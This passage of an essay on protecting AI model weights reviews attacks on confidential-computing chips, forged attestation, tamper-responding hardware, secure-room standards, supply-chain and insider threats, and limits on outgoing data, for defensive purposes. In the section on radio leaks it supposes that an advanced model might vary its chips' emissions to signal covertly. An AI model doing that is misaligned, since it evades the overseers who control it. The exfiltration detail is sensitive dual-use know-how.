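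Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in the WireTap group, extended the threat to DDR5, which current servers use. The paper puts the cost at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, and says that hobbyists could carry out the attack with second-hand equipment. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which an operator already does.

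| Attack | Products broken | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secret data, and the ability to alter or replay memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

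The attacks all exploited the way server chips use AES, without breaking AES itself. The chips encrypt memory deterministically, so under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. Somebody watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, which can be enough to reveal a secret. The chips also have no replay protection, so they cannot detect when somebody replaces a block with an older version. Intel's SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption that changed with every write, but keeping track of those changes takes memory and time. Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker design as a trade-off for raising the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

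The lack of replay protection also matters for Christiano's digital person. If the counter that prevents rewinding were kept in protected memory, a host who can restore old memory contents might reset it, so it would have to be in a separate device.

### How a broken CPU undermined claims about GPUs

Chuang and colleagues' most valuable find was an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date firmware. SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single Intel-signed program that certifies the rest of the machine. With that program's key, the researchers could sign any report they liked, including one that falsely identified an unprotected computer as protected.

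The researchers could deceive people who relied on NVIDIA's chip without breaking the chip itself. A GPU's attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in protected mode exists somewhere, but the protected CPU's report is needed to show that the GPU is in the same system. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they could present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built on a software kit from Phala Network, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

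For a developer who releases weights only to machines that pass attestation, this is worse than a leak from one server. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to make any computer look protected. If the developer's key server accepted every genuine Intel chip with current firmware, guards at the developer's own data centre would not prevent this attack. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server, but his computer would pass the attestation check and receive the decryption key.

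The researchers also extracted the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that kept its transactions private with SGX, directly from the network's own enclave, so protecting only the attestation programs would not have been enough. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### The vendors' reply

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), about Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), about TEE.fail, both say the company plans no mitigations because its published threat model excludes these attacks.

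Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* likewise blames exaggerated promises and misconceptions among companies large and small. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, defended the chips, arguing that their main benefits are protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and proving which code is running. He said that resisting every physical attack would take the kind of tamper-proofing found in specialised devices for storing keys.

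Stubbs seems right about what the chips can do, and Schneier seems right about why many customers have bought them. Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers designed the server versions for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers who tap the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but its system depends on CPUs whose makers do not promise protection against attackers who tap the memory a few centimetres away.

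### What is left, depending on the operator

The protection is still worth having if the operator is honest and keeps strangers away from the hardware. An intruder who takes over an ordinary server through the network can copy the weights from its memory. On a protected server he sees encrypted data, and he cannot remotely install a circuit board to get around the encryption. Other customers on the machine and remote administrators face the same barrier. To get past it, any of them would have to exploit a flaw in the chip or the protected software, and although such flaws exist, this makes theft harder.

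Even an honest company may employ a technician who would attack its machines. KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM and that the attack leaves no trace. The device it requires costs only 50 euros, so the main expense of attacking a model worth billions of dollars would be getting somebody to the right server. Guarded buildings and staff vetting have to make that difficult.

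Protected chips offer little protection against a dishonest operator, who has physical access, controls the operating system and can take as long as he wants. A customer who uses them to hide prompts from the host is still protected from curious employees and accidental logs. But the host could read the prompts by attacking its own machines, either by choice or because a government ordered it to. It could also extract the key from one chip, use it to forge attestations, and send customers to unprotected servers. Someone who compared many attestation reports might notice that hundreds of servers shared one chip's identity, but each customer normally sees only a few reports.

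The obvious remedy is to stop trusting every genuine chip. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and some are building lists of individual CPUs known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation operating a machine should endorse it. These measures would stop a thief with a server at home, but they require trust in the operator, which the technology was supposed to make unnecessary. They therefore help a developer who runs its own data centres much more than a customer who distrusts the host.

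### Attacks without a screwdriver

Excluding physical attacks is harder to defend because the chips don't reliably stop other attacks either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. AMD's design gives each firmware version a different attestation key so that an outdated machine cannot pass for an updated one. Anyone who has the seed can derive the key for any version, and no update can replace the seed because it is fixed in fuses.

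Milan dates from 2021, and newer processors may not have the same flaws. But data centres keep servers for years, and a key server that still accepts Milan chips is no safer than those chips. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists several other failures. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found that AMD used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. The flaw allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode.

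Side channels are another weak point. TDXRay, a set of tools that run on the host, traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, down to the small blocks the processor fetches at one time. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, classes all the techniques in that research as known behaviour outside its own product's threat model, and advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. Matrix multiplication mostly meets that standard already, because its steps run in the same order whatever the numbers are. But when a model looks up a word in a table, the memory it reads depends on the word, so prompts are probably more exposed to this tracing than weights.

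### What changed in 2026

Manufacturers can fix firmware more easily than memory encryption. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit, even though the flaw was outside the threat model according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing CPUs. According to *TEE Anchor*, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

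Software can work around part of the problem. According to a news report quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, the researchers proposed putting a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, so that repeated values no longer look the same. That would halve the usable memory, which might be acceptable for a program that handles only keys, but less so for a model.

The main advance is that the protection can now cover more chips at once. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, added NVLink encryption, so several GPUs can exchange data without exposing it. VentureBeat describes the next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first to protect a whole rack, encrypting every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In June 2026, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that production had begun and named eleven cloud companies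 adopting NVIDIA's protected computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. The GPUs in one rack have about 20 terabytes of memory, more than ten times what Kimi K3's weights need. This wider protection removes the most serious gap that Gu and colleagues found.

Unlike homomorphic encryption, this protection slows computation only slightly. NVIDIA tested a Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell chips and reported minimal overhead across different numbers of users and lengths of text.

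The new rack's resistance to physical attack is less clear. TEE.fail worked on encrypted memory too, so encrypting every connection is not enough by itself. Resistance also depends on whether the same data encrypts differently each time and whether the chip detects replayed old data. The rack also has many more parts to check. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system. If the check missed one part, an attacker might replace it with his own and receive whatever the other parts sent to it.

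### What the SL5 draft still asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, sets out requirements for SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to a billion dollars and several years. The difficulty of opening a chip package would not deter such an attacker, so the draft requires tamper protection wherever secrets are unencrypted, including in a GPU's processing cores and memory. A chip might, for example, erase its secrets when it detects tampering. Commercial threat models exclude this kind of tampering.

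In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also object to the GPU's dependence on the CPU. Blackwell relies on a protected CPU to isolate memory and verify code. The researchers want AI chips to handle both tasks themselves, so that even a fully compromised host could not read the weights. Data would arrive encrypted. The AI chip would decrypt it only after shutting the host out, and would encrypt it again before letting the host back in. TEE.fail's attack on the CPU's memory would then give an attacker much less.

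GPUs also lack a safeguard on the order of operations. A GPU can check that the developer has signed each small program it runs, but a hostile host might run those programs in an unapproved order and so move secret data to where the host can read it. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the AI chip's firmware checks the order, and the CPU does not have to be trusted. A developer could instead merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This would not require the manufacturer's help, but it might make the developer's software more complicated.

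The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. New chip security features take years to develop, so companies have to influence the designs well before they buy the hardware. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### The signatures behind attestation

Attestation uses public-key signatures, nearly all of them on elliptic curves. Intel signs its reports with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, on a 256-bit curve, the size that the undisclosed discoveries of 2026 have cast doubt on. AMD and NVIDIA use ECDSA on a 384-bit curve, and the AMD certificates above the chip's key in the certificate chain use 4,096-bit RSA.

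A practical attack on one of these schemes would have much the same effect as TEE.fail, but would not require physical access to a server. The attacker could calculate a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate and then sign false reports. Lists of approved CPUs would not help, because the attacker could impersonate a CPU on the list. An attacker who could calculate the manufacturer's root key could issue certificates for chips that never existed. Intel's root key is also on a 256-bit curve, so a practical attack on that curve would undermine every SGX and TDX attestation.

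Memory encryption uses AES, so a weakness in signatures would not by itself expose weights already loaded on a protected server. The weights would be at risk the next time a key server checked an attestation before releasing their key. Until chips with post-quantum attestation are common, a developer with its own data centres could require a second proof that does not depend on elliptic curves, such as a secret AES key that staff install in each server by hand. A customer using somebody else's machines has no equivalent, because the operator would install the key.

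## Protecting the machines and the building

The makers of protected chips do not promise that the chips will stop an attacker with physical access, and one published attack needs a circuit board that costs less than 50 euros. Under premise 3, the machines and the site have to keep that attacker out. This is necessary even if everything is encrypted, because, as RAND points out, an intruder who reaches a machine once can leave behind a device that records the key when an authorised user next enters it. Almost 12 percent of the more than 20,000 data breaches published by American government bodies involved some physical element.

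### Boxes that erase their own keys

Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it, as a seal on an electricity meter does. A broken seal is more useful against tampering, which the developer can reverse, than against theft. Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to open, for example because the maker has set the circuits in hard resin. Tamper-responding hardware detects an attempt to open it and erases its secrets before the intruder reaches them.

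FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold keys and encrypt data, grades these protections on four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a guide for engineers, describes them. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-grade parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys as soon as somebody opens a cover or door. Level 4 extends detection to the whole enclosure, so drilling through a side wall also triggers it, and requires defences against attackers who force the device to make errors. According to an overview by the testing company atsec (2019), Levels 3 and 4 also include tests of defences against side channels.

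Banks keep the keys that protect card PINs in hardware security modules, sealed computers that encrypt and sign on request but are designed never to release the key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes AI chips that can prove how people have used them, and describes how a sealed enclosure can detect tampering. A fine conductive mesh surrounds the circuits, and sensors measure its resistance or capacitance. Cutting the mesh changes the reading, which causes the device to erase its keys. A battery keeps the sensors running when somebody unplugs the device.

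Protecting a key-storage module from tampering is feasible because there is so little to protect. The module can erase a 32-byte key almost instantly. Its circuits produce modest heat, which can escape through a solid case. When a module fails, its owner can discard it and load the keys into a new one.

In April 2025 only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating. The number may have changed, since according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, certificates under the previous version of the standard had moved to a historical list by 21 September 2026. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these products, but thought that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. The makers publish little about their defences, which goes against Kerckhoffs's rule. Petrie and Aarne explain that such secrecy is common in this field because physical protection favours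 the attacker more than cryptography does.

Attackers can also extract keys from a hardware module without opening it. In 2001 the Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton did this to an older IBM module by sending its software a sequence of permitted commands.

Some newer enclosures need no battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a type whose key is derived from the enclosure's physical properties, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne caution that deriving a key this way might take seconds, while some attacks must be countered within milliseconds.

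### Why a rack of GPUs is harder to seal

A developer could put the key to a model's weights in a hardware security module today. But GPUs need the weights unencrypted in their own memory, which is outside the module. RAND has recommended developing a similar module specialised for AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important projects in the field.

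Heat is the most obvious obstacle. One NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 produces about 86 kilowatts, roughly as much as 40 household fan heaters. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the enclosure, and fast data links have to pass through it too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes reconciling these needs with tamper protection as an unsolved challenge. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam while radio sensors monitor the foam's exact shape, or sealing the coolant in a loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall. They cite a radio-sensing prototype that researchers had tested only against metal probes.

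Ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, but some of the chips inside will fail. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had interrupted the training of Llama 3 about 220 times in 54 days, on a system of 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have six or seven such faults a year. The builder would therefore have to include spare chips and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in racks where every chip connects to central switches than in grids like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

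A rack also has far more data to erase. The H100's memory is not encrypted, so destroying a key does not erase weights already loaded there. Erasing them would require cutting the rack's power and waiting for the memory to fade. Fading normally takes seconds, but cold slows it down, and RAND lists attacks that recover keys from frozen memory chips.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need fewer changes to the equipment inside. But they have more surface to attack, and a single breach exposes more chips. As an extreme case, Petrie and Aarne mention enclosing an entire data centre.

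### The rooms in the SL5 draft

In the SL5 Task Force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues start from ICD 705, the American standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and call an area built to it a Red Zone. Any machine with a network path to the weights or other protected secrets must be in a Red Zone. Areas without such a path are Black Zones and can be in the same building.

| Measure | Threat it answers |
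|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and normally no windows | Break-ins, and eavesdropping from outside |
| Motion sensors, and sensors at every entry point | Intruders who get past the outer fences and guards |
| Pairs of interlocked doors with several identity checks | Strangers who follow an employee in or borrow a badge |
| Two cleared people present at all times, and escorts for everyone else | A lone employee or technician who wants to attach a device |
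| Radio shielding and separate power conditioning for the zone | Eavesdropping on emissions or power use from outside |
| Shielded racks | A receiver already inside the zone |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Bugs and hacked phones |
| Alarmed, hardened conduit for cables leaving the zone | Wiretaps |

ICD 705 gives guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is in the open, and fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. Racks of running machines presumably count as open. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights to a portable drive at two gigabytes a second would take 13 minutes, so guards who arrive within five minutes should interrupt a burglar before he finishes. He may still have time to attach a small device for later use, so inspections after an alarm matter as much as the guards' speed.

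The two-person rule will be expensive in a hall that needs frequent repairs. A technician from the chip's manufacturer would need an escort with the company's highest clearance on every visit, and the company would have to log everything the technician did.

Locks, alarms and cameras also run on software. RAND cites activists who gained access to hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada, and the breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers used the heating and ventilation system to reach the network and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. An AI data centre depends on its cooling far more than a shop does. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several zones share.

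Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the site, whereas government officials accredit rooms for classified material. The draft leaves open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A company under commercial pressure to open a data centre would have a reason to be lenient.

The design suits only some uses of a model because it forbids any connection to outside networks. It is intended mainly for a laboratory whose models do AI research internally. A company that sells a model's answers online would need a different arrangement for the machines that serve customers.

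### What leaks through radio waves and power cables

When a transistor switches, it draws a little current and emits a little radio noise, both of which can depend on the data it is processing. Someone who records enough of these signals can sometimes work out the data. American research on such leaks, known by the code name TEMPEST, began around the Second World War.

These channels carry data slowly, which protects weights much better than keys. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key would take about four minutes to leak, and Kimi K3's weights would take about 400,000 years. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way. But a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key. In one experiment RAND cites, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000.

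Experiments on neural networks have so far needed sensors close to the hardware. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from the radio emissions of a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip found in household appliances. They held a probe close to the chip and knew the networks' inputs. In work published in 2022, Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable and could infer a network's layout but not its weights.

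A frontier model would be a much harder target because many chips share the work and process many requests at once. Both experiments also required a sensor within centimetres of the equipment, and the two-person rule should keep strangers from placing one there. But RAND warns that AI chips are more vulnerable because they are relatively new, and it expects more specialised attacks.

The SL5 draft requires shielded racks to weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, letting through one ten-billionth of the power. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether less shielding would be enough. They also want the racks because an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send messages. Researchers have used malicious software to make ordinary computers transmit data by radio through a disk cable or the memory connections, so such signaling is at least physically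 possible.

### Hardware altered before delivery

These rooms don't help if a chip arrives with a hidden flaw. The best-known case of a compromised supplier is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. RAND says this ownership gave the two agencies access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Customers who checked their deliveries for broken seals would have found nothing wrong, because the manufacturer itself had weakened the machines.

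Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The tests would check, for example, that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Companies would also inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical measurements before first use and periodically afterwards.

Such tests can show that a security feature is broken, but they are unlikely to find a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular input. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have 208 billion transistors, and examining a chip layer by layer destroys it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the chemical treatment of some transistors could weaken a chip's random number generator without altering its wiring. A year later, other researchers found that electron microscopes can reveal such changes, but nobody can examine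 every chip in a data centre that way.

Inspecting a random sample of chips works well only against widespread alterations. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine one. A random sample of 100 would include at least one altered chip about 64 percent of the time. If the attacker altered a single chip and made sure it went to the right server, the sample would include that chip 1 percent of the time.

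Inspectors also need a trustworthy design to compare a chip with. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of a small security processor so that outsiders can check it against scans of randomly chosen chips. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions and take a majority vote. Neither idea is easy to apply to the GPU itself, because its design is a trade secret and a developer cannot swap in equivalent chips from two other companies. The American government has a programme of vetted chip factories, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

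### When a state takes the site

RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to steal model weights. Burglars in Chicago incapacitated a guard at a data centre and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND thinks a state with trained forces could take over a data centre without too much difficulty, and that the main obstacle is the retaliation this would provoke. That obstacle is largely missing when the state seizes a data centre on its own territory.

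No company can defend a building against an army, but it can try to make any model weights the soldiers seize useless to them. If the weights on the disks are encrypted, erasing every copy of the key makes them unreadable, and a machine can do that faster than anyone can break down a door. If weights are also loaded in unencrypted GPU memory, a person or an automatic system must cut the power in time to erase them.

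Erasure does not protect a second copy of the weights at another site, a backup of the key, or anything the engineers remember. The government also keeps the chips and may keep the staff. Conversations in progress are lost unless the operator has saved them elsewhere. A customer can usually start again, but the software person in Christiano's essay would die if the only copy of their state were erased.

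Erasing the key protects against a state only if nobody can restore it, since soldiers can threaten anyone who can. RAND's SL5 measures accordingly include keys with no recovery route and a strong preference for security over availability. But a developer who destroys the only key to a model loses the model and has to pay for another training run. A compromise is to split a backup key among five people in different countries so that any three can restore it together. With a suitable splitting method, two shares reveal nothing about the key. Splitting the key makes coercion harder, but it also means any three holders could betray the developer by restoring it themselves.

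False alarms are the everyday drawback of tamper detection. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks and each one raises a false alarm once in ten years, or 100 a year across the site. If each alarm erases only that rack's keys, staff can reload the rack as part of routine maintenance. If each alarm erases the whole site's keys, the service goes down about twice a week. Even a milder response interrupts work. A widely used hardware security module locks after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or somebody resets the device, according to Thales' *Tamper Protection*.

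Automatic erasure also lets a saboteur who only wants to stop the service do so by setting off the alarm. Leaving the decision to staff avoids this, but they may hesitate or be held at gunpoint. If the machines are seized under a court order, erasing the keys could be a crime.

### Whether companies can do this themselves

Gekker and colleagues argue that only governments have the powers and capabilities SL5 requires, such as the ability to designate secure sites with classified protections and run counterintelligence against foreign spies. They estimate that private investment could achieve SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. They also argue that each additional layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. The experts they consulted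 ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states as the most important project.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendations on testing and auditing, but it is less relevant to whether a private company can run counterintelligence.

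The SL5 Task Force argues that companies should start before there is a government programme. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a company that waits for a government programme may buy the wrong ones. The two sides are closer than this suggests. The task force concedes in its draft that government involvement may be necessary, particularly for vetting staff, and thanks Gekker for contributing.

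Experts disagree about how much security to aim for and how to achieve it. Some of those RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The Task Force seems right about the building itself. A company can buy walls, shielding and interlocked doors, and defence contractors already work in rooms built to these standards. Protection against seizure by a foreign state depends on a government, because a company has no army and cannot threaten another country with sanctions. A government that guards the site can also enter it, so this help is unsuitable for anyone who wants to keep the weights from that government too.

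## Access control, insiders and limits on outgoing data

Walls, guards and interlocked doors keep strangers away from the machines, but a developer has to let some people in and trust some programs with the weights. Premise 4 is that none of those people or programs will start acting on behalf of anyone but the developer. Cryptography probably supports this premise less than the others, because authorised users already have the access that encryption denies to everyone else.

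### Where the security levels come from

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and sorted 38 ways to steal weights into nine groups. For most of these methods, they found evidence of use against a real system. The experts then scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. A system reaches a given level if it can probably stop the class of attacker with the same number.

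| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, and access only to what each job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people, two independent layers of defence |
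| SL4 | Standard operations of leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected chips, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

If each of eight independent layers stopped an attacker half the time, he would get through all eight about once in 256 attempts. As with the seven premises, this figure depends on independence, and his chances are much better if one bribed administrator can defeat several layers.

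The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about bribery, suppliers and physical break-ins, for which there is less public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of known incidents will understate the danger. The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders are a serious risk and that companies should work hard to reduce it.

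### Ways round the encryption

One of the 38 methods is to find a flaw in the encryption or login scheme itself. A few others weaken the scheme indirectly, for example through a backdoor planted in a standard. RAND expected that only a few states could attack the basic ciphers. That group may have grown since, given that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing their own models.

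Fifteen of the methods avoid the encryption. Four use real credentials, such as a password that an employee typed into a fake login page. Three depend on the owner's mistakes: a wrong setting, a forgotten copy on a less secure server, or an older way of logging in that still works. Another three go through suppliers, and five target people, for example by bribing or extorting them. These methods do not always take much skill. Lapsus$, a loose group whose members included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft and NVIDIA largely by deceiving people.

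The two leaks of leading models that RAND counts also involved no codebreaking. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and by March somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights got out through a trusted recipient. Encryption could not have prevented this, because the recipients needed unencrypted weights to run the models.

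Accidents can expose as much data as theft. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, according to a September 2023 news report that RAND cites. That is about 24 times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

### Turning an employee

RAND explains that a spy trying to recruit an employee can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's convictions. He might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaked files will help slow it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied inside American intelligence for well over a decade, through her opposition to American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it for money.

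States can also threaten an employee's family, or train someone to become a strong job candidate years before choosing which company to target. It is easy to train candidates for AI companies in advance because these companies look for similar qualifications.

The best-known prosecution in the field concerns training infrastructure and chips, not weights. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described how a Google engineer left with more than 500 confidential documents, even though many people consider Google a leader in security. The engineer had permission to be in the building and to use the network. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

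The SL5 draft describes a state-backed opponent with 1,000 experts and a budget of $1 billion. Bribing an employee with $5 million would use half a percent of that budget. An engineer at a leading AI company may already be too rich to find $5 million tempting, but wealth doesn't protect him from threats or make him less open to an appeal to his beliefs.

The draft proposes sorting staff into five tiers according to what they can access. The lowest tier gets basic background checks. For the top two, candidates and their references are also interviewed. Monitoring becomes more intensive with each tier, and some restrictions continue after an employee leaves.

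Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is good enough. A company cannot search an intelligence agency's files for a candidate's foreign contacts. However, government clearance would be hard to apply to existing staff. Thiergart said in her talk that American clearances take too long for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not American citizens.

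### Limiting what one person can do

Vetting will miss some people, so the other controls are meant to limit the damage any one of them can do. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access the job requires. Suppose each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing the weights for someone else. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 63 percent with 1,000 such people and 2 percent with 20.

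For SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own programs on them through a connection with limited output. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it would make this disagreement less important, because each researcher would add much less risk.

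Least privilege also means limiting how long access lasts, because an employee whose permission expires after a day is a less useful target than one with permanent access. But companies often keep emergency accounts that bypass several protections at once, and people in operations or the legal department may hold them. RAND was particularly worried about these accounts because some holders know little about computer security.

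Requiring two people to approve a request is meant to stop a lone insider. If one employee in a thousand would cooperate with a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so in about one case in a million. The real protection is weaker, because a recruiter does not choose at random and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it carefully. The rule gives no protection if the software lets someone skip the second approval. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, by splitting a secret between two people. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must come from the top tier of vetted staff.

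A customer interface that resists copying of the model might accept and return only text. Researchers who adjust the model need more access, so RAND describes an interface that lets them send numbers into the model and get results back without seeing the weights. Such an interface is hard to design, because even a function that returns one weight per call reveals the whole model to anyone who can call it often enough. Much existing work also depends on broader access, since the popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, let the user read all the weights.

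The remaining control is to let the machines run only programs that someone has tested and signed. This prevents intruders and dishonest employees from running their own programs to copy the AI system. It does not help if a signed program is itself malicious. In 2020 attackers planted code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, and thousands of organisations installed the update.

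### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues combine these controls in what they call a weight enclave. The developer first builds a private network with no connection to the outside world. The network can cover several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. A smaller group of machines within this network, all in a single building, holds the weights. Training, running and studying the model all happen on these machines. Mark Dowd, a security researcher whom RAND quotes, says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", so the machines contain as little software as possible.

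Researchers cannot program interactively inside the enclave, because every program has to pass its tests and be signed before it runs there. Work that does not need direct access to the weights happens in the rest of the private network, where the rules are looser. If the model designs and writes its own experiments, those also run there, in confined environments with few privileges. The people in charge can therefore try a lot of unreviewed code on machines that do not hold the weights.

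A company's most capable model may have no customers yet. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An unreleased model may be the one a thief wants most, and it is also the easiest kind to keep in an enclave.

Two enclaves are not allowed to have a direct network connection, which makes it difficult to train one model at several sites. Such training normally requires machines to exchange corrections to the weights over a network many times a day. For a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each, one full set of corrections takes up two terabytes. Any transfer too large for the enclave's slow outgoing line has to travel on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery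 a day, but concede that the rule may make the rest infeasible.

The drives are also an exception to the enclave's main protection, because they give staff an approved way to carry very large files out of the building. Preventing theft by this route depends on encryption, escorts and approval by two people.

### How slowly the weights could leave

An enclave has to send out results, and a line that carries results can also carry the model's weights. The developer can cap the line's speed so that it is of little use to a thief. If hardware enforces the cap, an intruder who controls every computer inside the enclave still cannot raise it. The cap also slows theft by an intruder nobody has noticed.

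Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 185 days to send at one megabit a second and about 51 years at 10 kilobits a second. But a thief might not need the complete file. RAND points out that many models still work fairly well with each weight reduced to four bits. Many also consist of separate parts called experts, and as little as a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

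| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
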